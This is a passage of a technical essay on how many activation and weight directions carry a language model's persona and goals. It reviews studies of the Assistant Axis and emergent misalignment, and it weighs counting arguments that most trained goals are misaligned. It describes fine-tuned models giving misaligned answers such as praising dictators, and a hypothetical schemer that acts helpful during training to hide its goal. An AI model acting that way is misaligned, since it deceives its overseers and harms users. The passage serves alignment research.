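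A layer can have many feature directions even if its activations vary mostly along a few. The covariance matrix depends on how often and how strongly the network uses each feature, not just on the number of features. Suppose a layer has 28,000 features with independent strengths and nearly orthogonal directions. If ten of them account for 90 percent of the variance, as in the earlier example in 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 12. The network can still use any of the other 27,990 directions when they are relevant to an input.

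Low nearest-neighbour dimension is also compatible with superposition. If only ten features are active on a given input, small changes in their strengths move the activation in only ten directions. Other inputs use other sets of ten, so the full set of activations can extend in thousands of directions even though each part of it is ten-dimensional. A sample would need many inputs with the same active features to reveal this structure, so the published estimates do not confirm superposition.

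Whether a network's representations are nearly orthogonal depends on whether one compares activations or feature directions. Two activations can have a large cosine similarity because they share a mean or a few dominant features, while the directions of two unrelated features are almost orthogonal. A disposition that corresponds to a rarely active feature may contribute almost nothing to the variance on ordinary inputs, so a low measured dimension would not rule it out. Averaging activations over many inputs, as researchers do to build a persona space, hides such features further, because a feature active on one input in a thousand keeps only a thousandth of its strength in the average.

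## How many directions carry a model's persona and dispositions

No one has located a goal in a language model's activations. Researchers have instead measured personas, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines as stable, recognisable sets of dispositions that one can interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. In the models studied so far, between a few and a few dozen directions account for most of the measured differences between personas. That number depends heavily on which personas researchers compare and in which language. Directions linked to misbehaviour differ more from one case to another than early work suggested.

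### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help list 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five prompts telling the model to play it, and each prompt was paired with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role. A judge model marked whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all.

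Lu and colleagues averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words in the responses that passed. They averaged full and partial performances of a role separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors and computed the principal components, the directions along which the roles differ most.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70 percent of variance | Participation ratio, at most | Typical cosine of two roles, at least |
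|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 39 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are calculated from the third. If k components account for 70 percent of the variance, the participation ratio is at most k/0.7², or about 2k. If the directions were isotropic in 5,120 dimensions, a common layer width for models of this size, the typical cosine would be 0.014, and a sample of 450 directions would need roughly 250 components to reach 70 percent. The roles are therefore far from isotropic in all three models, although Llama needs almost five times as many components as Gemma.

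The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. It is the only component that is clearly common to all three models. Each model has its own activation space, so directions in different models can't be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead calculated each role's cosine with a component, called its loading, and correlated the loadings between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, even the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56.

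The default Assistant, the character a model plays when not asked to play another, lies almost at one end of this first component. On the other nine of the top ten components, it lies well inside the range of the other roles. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, which points from the average of the fully played roles to the default Assistant. The cosine between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, so the first component accounts for at least half of the axis's squared length.

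Much of this structure seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the finished Gemma model's responses to its base version, which had only been pretrained, and repeated the analysis. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model. Both versions processed the same text, so this result concerns how they represent characters, not which characters they would adopt on their own.

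### What the count leaves out

A shortage of samples does not explain the low numbers, because 377 vectors can span up to 376 directions once the mean is subtracted, and only 19 accounted for most of the variance in Llama. The numbers were also low when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles. Four to seven components explained 70 percent of the variance across 240 traits, such as calm, flippant and bitter.

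The choice of roles is a more serious limit. A disposition adds nothing to the variance if none of the chosen roles has it, and very little if only one does. Suppose one role in 400 differs from the others along its own direction, by a distance equal to the typical size of the whole cloud. That direction would hold only about 0.25 percent of the variance and would be hard to pick out among hundreds of minor components. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data miss some dimensions of persona, since their list of roles is probably incomplete and prompts don't always elicit a role well.

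The remaining 30 percent of the variance may also matter for behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. Angels and demons lay at a similar distance from the Assistant along the axis, but the demon prompts led to more harmful answers, so the direction that best separates roles is a poor guide to whether a role is benevolent. Overall, position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, which means it explains about 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate.

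On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in a layer's activations. That is still more than average for so few directions, since even 450 directions would hold only about 9 percent of the variance in an isotropic cloud with 5,120 dimensions. Lu and colleagues think the rest of the variance mostly reflects the content and syntax of the response.

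### The same axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed the Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, November 2026). The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one.

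Sampling noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes, which have a cosine of 0.378. Axes from two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Noise of that size would reduce the cosine between two identical axes only to about 0.93. Translation could explain more, since a language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

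The Swahili axis has a cosine of 0.378 with the English axis. That is 27 times the typical cosine of two random directions in 5,120 dimensions, and by the cap estimate the chance of reaching it at random is below 10<sup>−150</sup>. But this model's role vectors are not isotropic. Two English roles have a typical cosine of at least 0.25, so the Swahili axis is only moderately closer to the English axis than two arbitrary characters are to each other. The average of 0.743 is well above both baselines.

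The axes for languages other than Chinese have an average cosine of 0.785 with one another, so a single common direction accounts for about 79 percent of their squared length. The rest differs by language. The Chinese axis has an average cosine of only 0.509 with the others, even though Chinese is one of the most common languages on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks. An analysis of one language would have missed these differences, and existing analyses may be missing others that depend on conditions nobody has varied yet.

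### Directions behind emergent misalignment

The roles a model plays on request may be weak evidence of the dispositions that training instils. Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour in a model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, gives more direct evidence. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

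One explanation is geometric. If a single direction in activation space influences many kinds of bad behaviour, a lesson about code that moves the model along this direction will change all of them together. Three papers from 2025 supported this idea with different methods:

- Wang and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after such training. The feature that changed most was a "toxic persona" direction.
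- Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors*, prompted models to show or suppress a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and took the difference between the average activations. Movement along these vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change the model's character.
- Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction from each of several models trained on different bad data. The cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

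Adding activation along such directions made models misbehave, and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour, so the directions causally affect behaviour.

Some later papers report very low numbers of directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering 13 fine-tuning datasets, reports an effective dimension (participation ratio) of 1.63 for the pooled data, with 77.5 percent of the variance on one component. The second figure largely determines the first, because a component with that share limits the participation ratio to at most 1.67. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten components hold 60 to 70 percent of the "misalignment information" in models that process images and text. But its formula decomposes the fine-tuned model's activations, not their difference from the original model's. Activations usually have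 a few dominant directions anyway, so a model with no misalignment might give a similar result.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenged the idea of a single direction. They noticed that the datasets behind the high cosines all consisted of people asking for advice. They therefore included insecure code, and also rewrote other datasets as programming tasks with the same content. They then compared the misalignment directions of the resulting models:

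| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
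| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Training on code-format data produced fewer misaligned answers, so the code directions may be noisier. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Li, Dai and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned, but removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

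They also found that the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's activation space (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Prompting a model to act evil produced no such pattern. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona.

### How much of the similarity is anisotropy

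Some of the similarity between these directions may arise because activations in general vary more along some axes than others. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the principal axes so that activations vary equally along all of them. They compared misalignment directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. The code and medical directions had the largest whitened cosine, 0.27, and the other five pairs had whitened cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

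These results suggest that each kind of bad data mostly has its own direction, with a modest shared part. The two studies differ on the details: code and medical advice overlapped most here but hardly at all in the Olmo model. Whitening gives directions with almost no variance as much weight as dominant ones, though a shared dominant direction could still affect behaviour. So the raw cosines probably overstate the overlap between misalignment directions, and the whitened ones may understate it.

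Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a shared subspace instead of a shared direction in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and no harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the average overlap between areas was 0.513, which is 657 times the score for random subspaces.

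That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random baseline in 5,120 dimensions is only 0.00078. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. The shared persona and style subspaces overlapped each other at 0.182, more than 100 times their own random baseline, although they represent different things. A comparison with isotropic directions can rule out pure chance, but the space is so anisotropic that nearly any two meaningful directions overlap more than random ones would.

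Interventions are stronger evidence. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. An important weakness is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. The subspace may therefore be needed to learn the bad examples at all, rather than specifically to generalise from them.

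Nadaf also tested whether persona is a free direction in weight space, one along which the loss hardly changes. Nadaf measured the curvature of a behaviour-based loss along eight weight directions taken from misaligned models and eight random ones. Total curvature was 6.9 times as high along the persona directions, and even the flattest of these had higher curvature than the flattest random direction. At least in this model, training data that bear on this behaviour could therefore constrain persona more tightly than most directions.

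### Low-rank and full fine-tuning move in opposite directions

The same training data can move a model towards or away from a persona direction, depending on how many ways the weights can change. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, which limits the rank of each weight correction. They defined the persona direction as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned responses. They then took the cosine between this direction and the shift that fine-tuning caused in the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts.

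| Training method | Cosine with the persona direction | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4 percent |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 3.4 percent |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3 percent |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3 percent |

The 3.4 percent figure comes from the main comparison with full fine-tuning. In the separate series that varied the rank, rank 32 gave 5.1 percent. The cosine of −0.10 comes from a single training run, and the average over four runs was −0.073.

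Cosines of 0.17 and −0.10 are far outside the range of chance for random directions, but they are still small. The persona direction accounts for about 3 percent of the squared length of the shift in the first case and 1 percent in the second. In all four instruction-tuned models that Drake and Eberstadt compared, whether trained on secure or insecure code and by either method, activations moved back towards those of the base model, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80. This common movement made up more than half of the squared length of the shift but did not predict misalignment, while a much smaller component did.

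In the secure-code controls, LoRA produced almost no movement along the persona direction, so the positive cosines after LoRA on insecure code reflect the insecure data. Full fine-tuning on secure code produced an average cosine of −0.065, nearly the same as on insecure code. Moving away from the persona therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code in this model, not a response to insecure examples.

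Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank correction has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses a persona the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning can build the mechanism and leaves the persona alone. In support of this, they found that pushing activations towards the persona reduced the training loss on insecure code at the start of training, but made almost no difference once full fine-tuning had finished. The push also reduced the loss on secure code, though by less.

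The pattern does not hold for every model. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any LoRA rank, but full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time. Removing that model's own persona direction from its activations cut the rate from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, so a single direction carried roughly half of the effect in this case. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction from insecure code, did not reduce the rate. The effect was more spread out in weight space. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they added more, up to a rank of 256.

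A direction can describe a disposition well and still be a bad target for intervention during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice while constantly pushing its activations away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three runs, whereas pushing in random directions left the rate at 15.5 to 19.4 percent. Their explanation is that fitting the harmful examples requires some movement along the persona direction, so training overcompensates for the push.

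### Whether a persona is a goal

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which can be shallow. A model can play Charles Darwin convincingly without any deeper change in what it represents as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes these representations more broadly. Lu and colleagues prompted their models to play roles, so their map may describe role-playing better than dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin think some personas, such as the Assistant and the "evil" persona, occupy stable regions that a model tends to enter and remain in. They call the evidence for these regions partial and note that the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space comes from a single study.

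They also propose that persona directions act as gateways. On this view, the weights already contain a large repertoire of behaviours, and a model's position along a few directions determines which are active. Similarly, the single dimension of a radio dial doesn't indicate how varied the programmes are. Four or nineteen coordinates might be enough to select a character, even if specifying its goals would take far more.

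The closest thing to a goal located inside a model is a direction that Gilg and colleagues identified in 2026, as described by Beckmann and Butlin. It tracks how strongly a model prefers a task. Activation along this direction is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email when the model is acting as the default Assistant, but it is strong for phishing when the model is in the evil persona. The direction therefore indicates that the current persona prefers a task, but which tasks that persona prefers must depend on something else.

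A persona can also be temporary. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They shifted the stored activations from its earlier responses along the Assistant Axis by about 15 percent, then asked the model who it was. It called itself a language model in all ten trials with the shift and a ghost in all ten without it. A second experiment suggested that, while the model processes a user's message, the same axis represents the user instead of the model's own persona. Position on this axis is a momentary state, whereas arguments about misaligned goals usually concern something that persists across conversations.

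A schemer would behave like a helpful assistant during training for its own reasons, so its persona might not reflect its goal at all. Lu and colleagues sorted responses by the character they displayed, and the emergent misalignment studies defined their directions using openly bad answers. Neither method would necessarily detect a goal that a model does not show in its responses.

The principal components also describe the characters that one trained model can play, while the "most goals" argument is about which models training might produce. The emergent misalignment studies are more relevant to that question because they compare separately fine-tuned models. But each comparison starts from a single pretrained model and uses a few datasets that researchers chose because they cause misbehaviour, so the results do not show how dispositions would vary across all possible training runs.

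## What low dimension does to each version of the "most goals" argument

Each version of the argument concerns the distribution of goals that different training runs might produce, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers have measured dimensions in activations and in weights, but these are only proxies for the dimension of that distribution. If they were good proxies, we could substitute them for D, and the effect would differ greatly between the three versions.

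### Version (a): near-orthogonality

Version (a) treats human values and an AI's goal as two directions in a space of dispositions. Its measure is the distribution of goal directions over training runs, and the relevant dimension is the participation ratio of that distribution. The closest available estimates come from persona space. Suppose k directions share the variance equally and human values lie within their span.

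When k is ten, about 6 percent of random goals have a cosine above 0.5 with human values, and another 6 percent have one below −0.5. A random goal is then no longer almost certain to be indifferent to human values. But it is exactly as likely to strongly oppose them as to resemble them, so the calculation gives no reason to expect alignment. Close agreement is also still rare, with only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a cosine above 0.9.

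The result depends strongly on k. The role vectors that Lu and colleagues collected have a participation ratio of at most 8 in Gemma and 39 in Llama. If the variance were spread equally over that many directions, the chance of a cosine above 0.5 would be about 8.5 percent for Gemma and 1 in 2,000 for Llama. With 300 equal directions, the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>, and version (a) is almost unaffected.

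Brown and Young (2026) compared goals across training runs in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. Each agent had 4.8 million weights, but ten hidden variables per agent were enough to model the agents' preferences well, and eight worked equally well. However, the objects differed only in four colours and six shapes, so the experiment could hardly have revealed more than ten dimensions. It therefore gives little idea of how many a richer environment would produce.

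A small k also matters only if human values lie along the main directions. If only a quarter of the squared length of the human-values direction falls within their span, a goal confined to that span can have a cosine of at most 0.5 with the human-values direction. Nobody has located a human-values direction in a model, so this share is unknown.

The calculation also assumes that goals average to zero. If training instead shifts every goal towards human values by as much as goals typically vary, the typical cosine with human values is about 0.7 in any dimension. It varies between runs by roughly 0.13 with ten equal directions and 0.014 with a thousand, so concentration makes a training process that is aimed well more reliable. Some evidence suggests that developers can produce such shifts. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewarded beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning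 run, and the model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Dispositions that move together like this have a common direction, and training can shift a model along it.

The best defense of version (a) is that persona measurements miss most of what matters, because researchers chose the roles and models played them on request. The distribution of underlying goals could still have hundreds of dimensions, which would make random goals nearly orthogonal to human values again. But version (a) depends just as heavily on the assumption that goals average out to zero, and high dimension would not establish that.

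### Version (b): the volume of acceptable goals

In version (b), each goal is a point, and the argument is about how much of the probability falls on acceptable points. The relevant dimension is again that of goals across training runs, but the position of the small subspace matters more than its dimension. In the earlier example, each of a hundred features had to fall within the acceptable nine tenths of its range, and the acceptable share was about 0.00003. If only ten of those features vary between runs and the other ninety are fixed at acceptable values, the share rises to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. If any of the ninety is fixed at an unacceptable value, the share is zero.

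Suppose a single random draw fixes those ninety values for every run. The chance that all of them are acceptable is about 0.00008, and multiplying by 35 percent gives the original 0.00003. Low dimension leaves the overall odds of a blind draw unchanged, but it makes failures common to all models instead of independent. In principle that helps developers, who could check the ninety fixed features in one model and know the result for all the others.

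Training data affect where models end up, so real training is not a blind draw. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models with seven or eight billion weights on survey questions that divide pairs of demographic groups. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 percent. Under supervised training, the share of one model's partisan answers that sided with the Democratic majority ranged from 0 to 99 percent. Preferences also shifted, but less, on questions the training data did not cover.

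Correcting a preference afterwards was harder. A second round of supervised training on a roughly balanced mixture could always restore balance, but for some starting models, no mixture could restore it when the sequence included reinforcement learning. Survey answers may be weak evidence of a model's goals, but the training data largely determined where these models lay along the feature Liu and colleagues chose, and a calculation of volume leaves out that influence.

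Defenders can answer that the acceptable range for each feature is far narrower than nine tenths once a powerful system optimises for the goal. If each of ten features must fall within the right tenth of its range, only one in ten billion goals is acceptable, so ten dimensions are enough for the argument to work.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of fragility mathematically. In one of its models, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state of the world, and a continuous function gives each state a human value from 0 to 1. Alignment training guarantees that, on states drawn from a fixed distribution, the AI's value function differs from the human one by more than α with probability less than β. An AI's value function is catastrophic if optimising for it ever more strongly drives human value to its minimum.

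They prove that a catastrophic function can always pass this test, however small α and β are. Roughly, the construction adds a thin spike to the human function at the state people value least. The test almost never samples a state on the spike, but a sufficiently strong optimiser reaches that state.

The theorem holds for every n, the number of degrees of freedom of the world, and its worked example uses n = 1, so it does not rely on high dimension. This n need not match the number of ways in which goals vary. Dimension does affect how wide an undetected error can be. If β is 1 percent and the test samples states evenly, a cube-shaped region of error can cover almost 1 percent of the range when n is 1, and about 95 percent of the range of every coordinate when n is 100.

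In another of their models, two dimensions of value are also enough for an AI to go wrong. An AI that runs a restaurant may correctly value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifice satisfaction completely because it trades them off at the wrong rate.

All of these results concern whether a bad value function exists, not how probable it is. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the function they construct as not particularly natural. They write that getting a probability would require a prior distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Their work is a good reason to worry about small errors under strong optimisation, but it does not give the share of goals that are acceptable, which version (b) needs.

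### Version (c): the free directions in weight space

Version (c) is about the weight settings in the solution set. Its natural measure is the distribution of final weights that training produces from random starting weights. A low threshold training dimension supports this version because it implies a great many free directions, though people sometimes treat low intrinsic dimension as a refutation. A task that imposes fewer constraints leaves more room for models that score equally well and differ elsewhere.

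A reward that leaves some directions in weight space free does not guarantee different goals. Samin's conclusion in *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* follows only if goals vary along those directions, training leaves the weights there at effectively random values, and those values amount to a coherent goal.

#### Do goals vary along free directions?

Gan and Isola's random changes to pretrained weights altered skills, which seems to support Samin, but Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. In each copy of the model, they gave every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty, which made some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. They then selected the best copies and combined their answers by voting, as Gan and Isola had done.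 OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for random weight changes with the same number of trials.

Dufour and colleagues also show that, to a first approximation, small weight changes act by shifting the scores of output tokens. Most of the gain then comes from varied outputs, selection and voting. Their results do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but the gains are possible without it.

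*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the same phenomenon to the width of the region of weights that produces a behaviour. The paper tested 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the best 20 for each model. In 12 of the models, at least one of the 20 still improved performance on new mathematics problems. On average, 20 percent of the kept changes did so. Useful changes are therefore common around some models and hard to find around others.

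None of these experiments measured goals. A suitable test would change the weights at random without reducing the reward, then check whether the altered models pursue different objectives in unfamiliar situations. Until someone does this for a capable model, the claim that goals vary along free directions is a conjecture.

#### Does training leave neutral traits at random values?

Training can move a trait a long way even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When a given answer always counts as having the same amount of the trait, the equation reduces to

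change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. For example, suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are flattering, and a step makes those answers 1.1 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises to 22 percent, whether or not the reward had anything to do with flattery.

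Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the training suggestions were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely tracked the change. Liu and colleagues found another indirect route, in which student models acquired a teacher model's value preferences from training data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

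Samin could reply that these traits were correlated with reward, whereas the goals of a system that always pursues reward would not be. But goals that earn equal reward can still be reinforced unequally. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates reinforcement learning in which the update to each option depends on its advantage over the average reward and on its current probability. Suppose that one motivation produces 6 percent of an AI's attempts and another produces 4 percent, both always succeed, and the remaining 90 percent of attempts fail. With small update steps, the toy model's equations imply that by the time 99 percent of attempts succeed, the more common motivation accounts for about 92 percent of the successes, up from 60 percent. If the two motivations start out equally common, luck in the first few samples can decide which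 one dominates.

These models show that rewarding all motivations equally can still produce an uneven spread of them. The outcome depends on which motivations earlier training made likely. Geodesic presents the models as aids to intuition and does not claim that language models behave the same way.

Reinforcement learning also seems to change language models much more along some directions than others. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-one part of the weight updates recovers more than 99 percent of the gains in reasoning, across eight models and seven algorithms.

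The maze agents provide the most direct evidence about goals. In the simplest training runs, each maze contained only one object, so the reward did not constrain how an agent would choose between two. Brown and Young used each agent's choices between some pairs of objects to give every object a score for that agent. For 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent.

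The agents' preferences also reflected their training. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals, especially shape, and values learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. A model with 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, predicted preferences from training histories alone. It worked for agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

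Each agent had only one random seed, and the networks were small. But a model given only the training history predicted these preferences well, which it could not have done if the seed had been the main influence on them. In this setting, at least, goals that the reward did not determine were far from arbitrary.

#### Could leftover randomness encode a goal?

Some starting values do survive training, as Belrose and Scherlis found in their small digit classifier. When they shifted the starting weights along one of the untouched directions, by anything from a thousandth of a unit to a thousand units, the final weights shifted by the same amount in the same direction and hardly changed otherwise. The rest of the network had therefore not adapted to that starting value. A goal stored there would have to arise by chance, in a form the rest of the network could already use.

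Random bits are very unlikely to spell out a complicated goal. The probability that they match one particular pattern of b bits is 2<sup>−b</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup> for a thousand bits. Selecting an existing goal takes far fewer bits. If training had built representations of a thousand possible objectives and a mechanism for choosing between them, about ten random bits could decide which one the system pursued. But training would have produced those objectives, so we could infer little about them from a share calculated over all conceivable goals.

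Randomness spread over many weights also tends to cancel out. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum essay, describes an analysis of networks that learn modular addition. Each row of input weights is, to a first approximation, a random draw from a fixed distribution, but the outputs are nearly correct because so many rows contribute to them. Concentration here counts against the idea of a random goal, because leftover noise could change a system's goal only if a few numbers had a large effect.

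Samin suggests that a different random seed could lead to a different goal. Researchers can partly test this. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the predictions of larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of smaller models never did. For ordinary text, the seed therefore seems to matter less in larger models. But two models could agree on ordinary text and still behave differently in situations the text does not cover.

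The best defence of version (c) gives up the claim that goals are random. The maze agents pursued objects that nobody had trained them to seek, and the arithmetic models learned to follow bad suggestions. Both results were unintended but systematic. In Geodesic's simulations, an aligned and a misaligned motivation could look identical throughout training and diverge only in new situations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains motivations less than actions, and treats this as both a danger and an opportunity to instil good motivations early. These findings are a serious reason for concern, but the concern depends on how training generalises, not on the number of free directions.

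### Does the argument hold for every reasonable measure?

Some defenders reply that the argument never assumed a uniform or isotropic measure. They hold that most goals are misaligned under any reasonable measure. Others think it is a mistake to count functions and prefer to count programs or bit strings, giving more weight to shorter ones.

The claim can't hold for every measure, since some measures put nearly all their weight on acceptable goals. Excluding those measures as unreasonable would assume the conclusion, unless there is an independent reason to think training does not resemble them. Gyges similarly argues that developers start their search from existing systems and human data, so the size of the whole space matters less than the structure of the part they can reach.

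If we weight goals by simplicity, the weights depend heavily on the language we use to describe the goals. As Cross and colleagues note, a simplicity prior can give a particular function an arbitrarily high or low probability, depending on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer whose programming language determines how long each description is. Suppose that human values take a million bits to describe from scratch, but only 20 bits in a system that has already learned human concepts from text. If each extra bit halves the weight, human values get a weight of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> in the first case and about one in a million in the second.

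A pretrained language model is presumably closer to the second case. This doesn't show that alignment is likely, because a rival goal with a 15-bit description would still be 32 times as probable as human values. The likelihood of alignment depends on which goals have short descriptions in a particular trained network, and nobody can yet measure that.

Critics have asked for a counting argument based on a measure that approximates real networks. One candidate is the neural network Gaussian process, which is the distribution over functions given by very wide networks with random weights. At least one prominent defender of the counting argument agrees that this would be the right kind of measure, but finds it hard to connect it to a trait like deception.

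Any proposed measure must also be consistent with the successes of deep learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels corrected this, even though countless other rules would have fitted the new levels. A measure on which nearly all rules that fit the data are bad would have predicted another failure.

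Defenders can fairly reply that researchers could see where the coin was, whereas a superintelligent system might face situations that no one can test in advance. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that close agreement with human values is improbable unless something in training favours it. This is close to Carlsmith's hazy argument.

### Directions that training rarely uses

Effective dimension describes where most of the variance lies. A defender may object that strong optimisation or a new situation could depend on the small remainder, and this is largely correct. Suppose that 1 percent of the plans available to an AI exploit an error in its values, and that these plans score highest by its own standards. A plan chosen at random exploits the error 1 percent of the time. The best of 100 random plans does so 63 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 does so 99.996 percent of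 the time. These figures do not depend on dimension. Adversarial examples are a real instance, since attacks can exploit directions in which ordinary images hardly vary.

A low measured dimension therefore can't show that a model is safe. But the objection requires evidence that the neglected directions contain something like a goal. The untouched directions in Belrose and Scherlis's network affected predictions on white noise, but erratic predictions on meaningless images are very different from the competent pursuit of an objective. The maze agents did pursue objects competently in new situations, and which object they pursued depended mostly on their training history. Rare directions deserve testing, especially in systems that search over many plans, but the number of such directions doesn't indicate how likely a hidden goal is.

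### Whether today's models represent later ones

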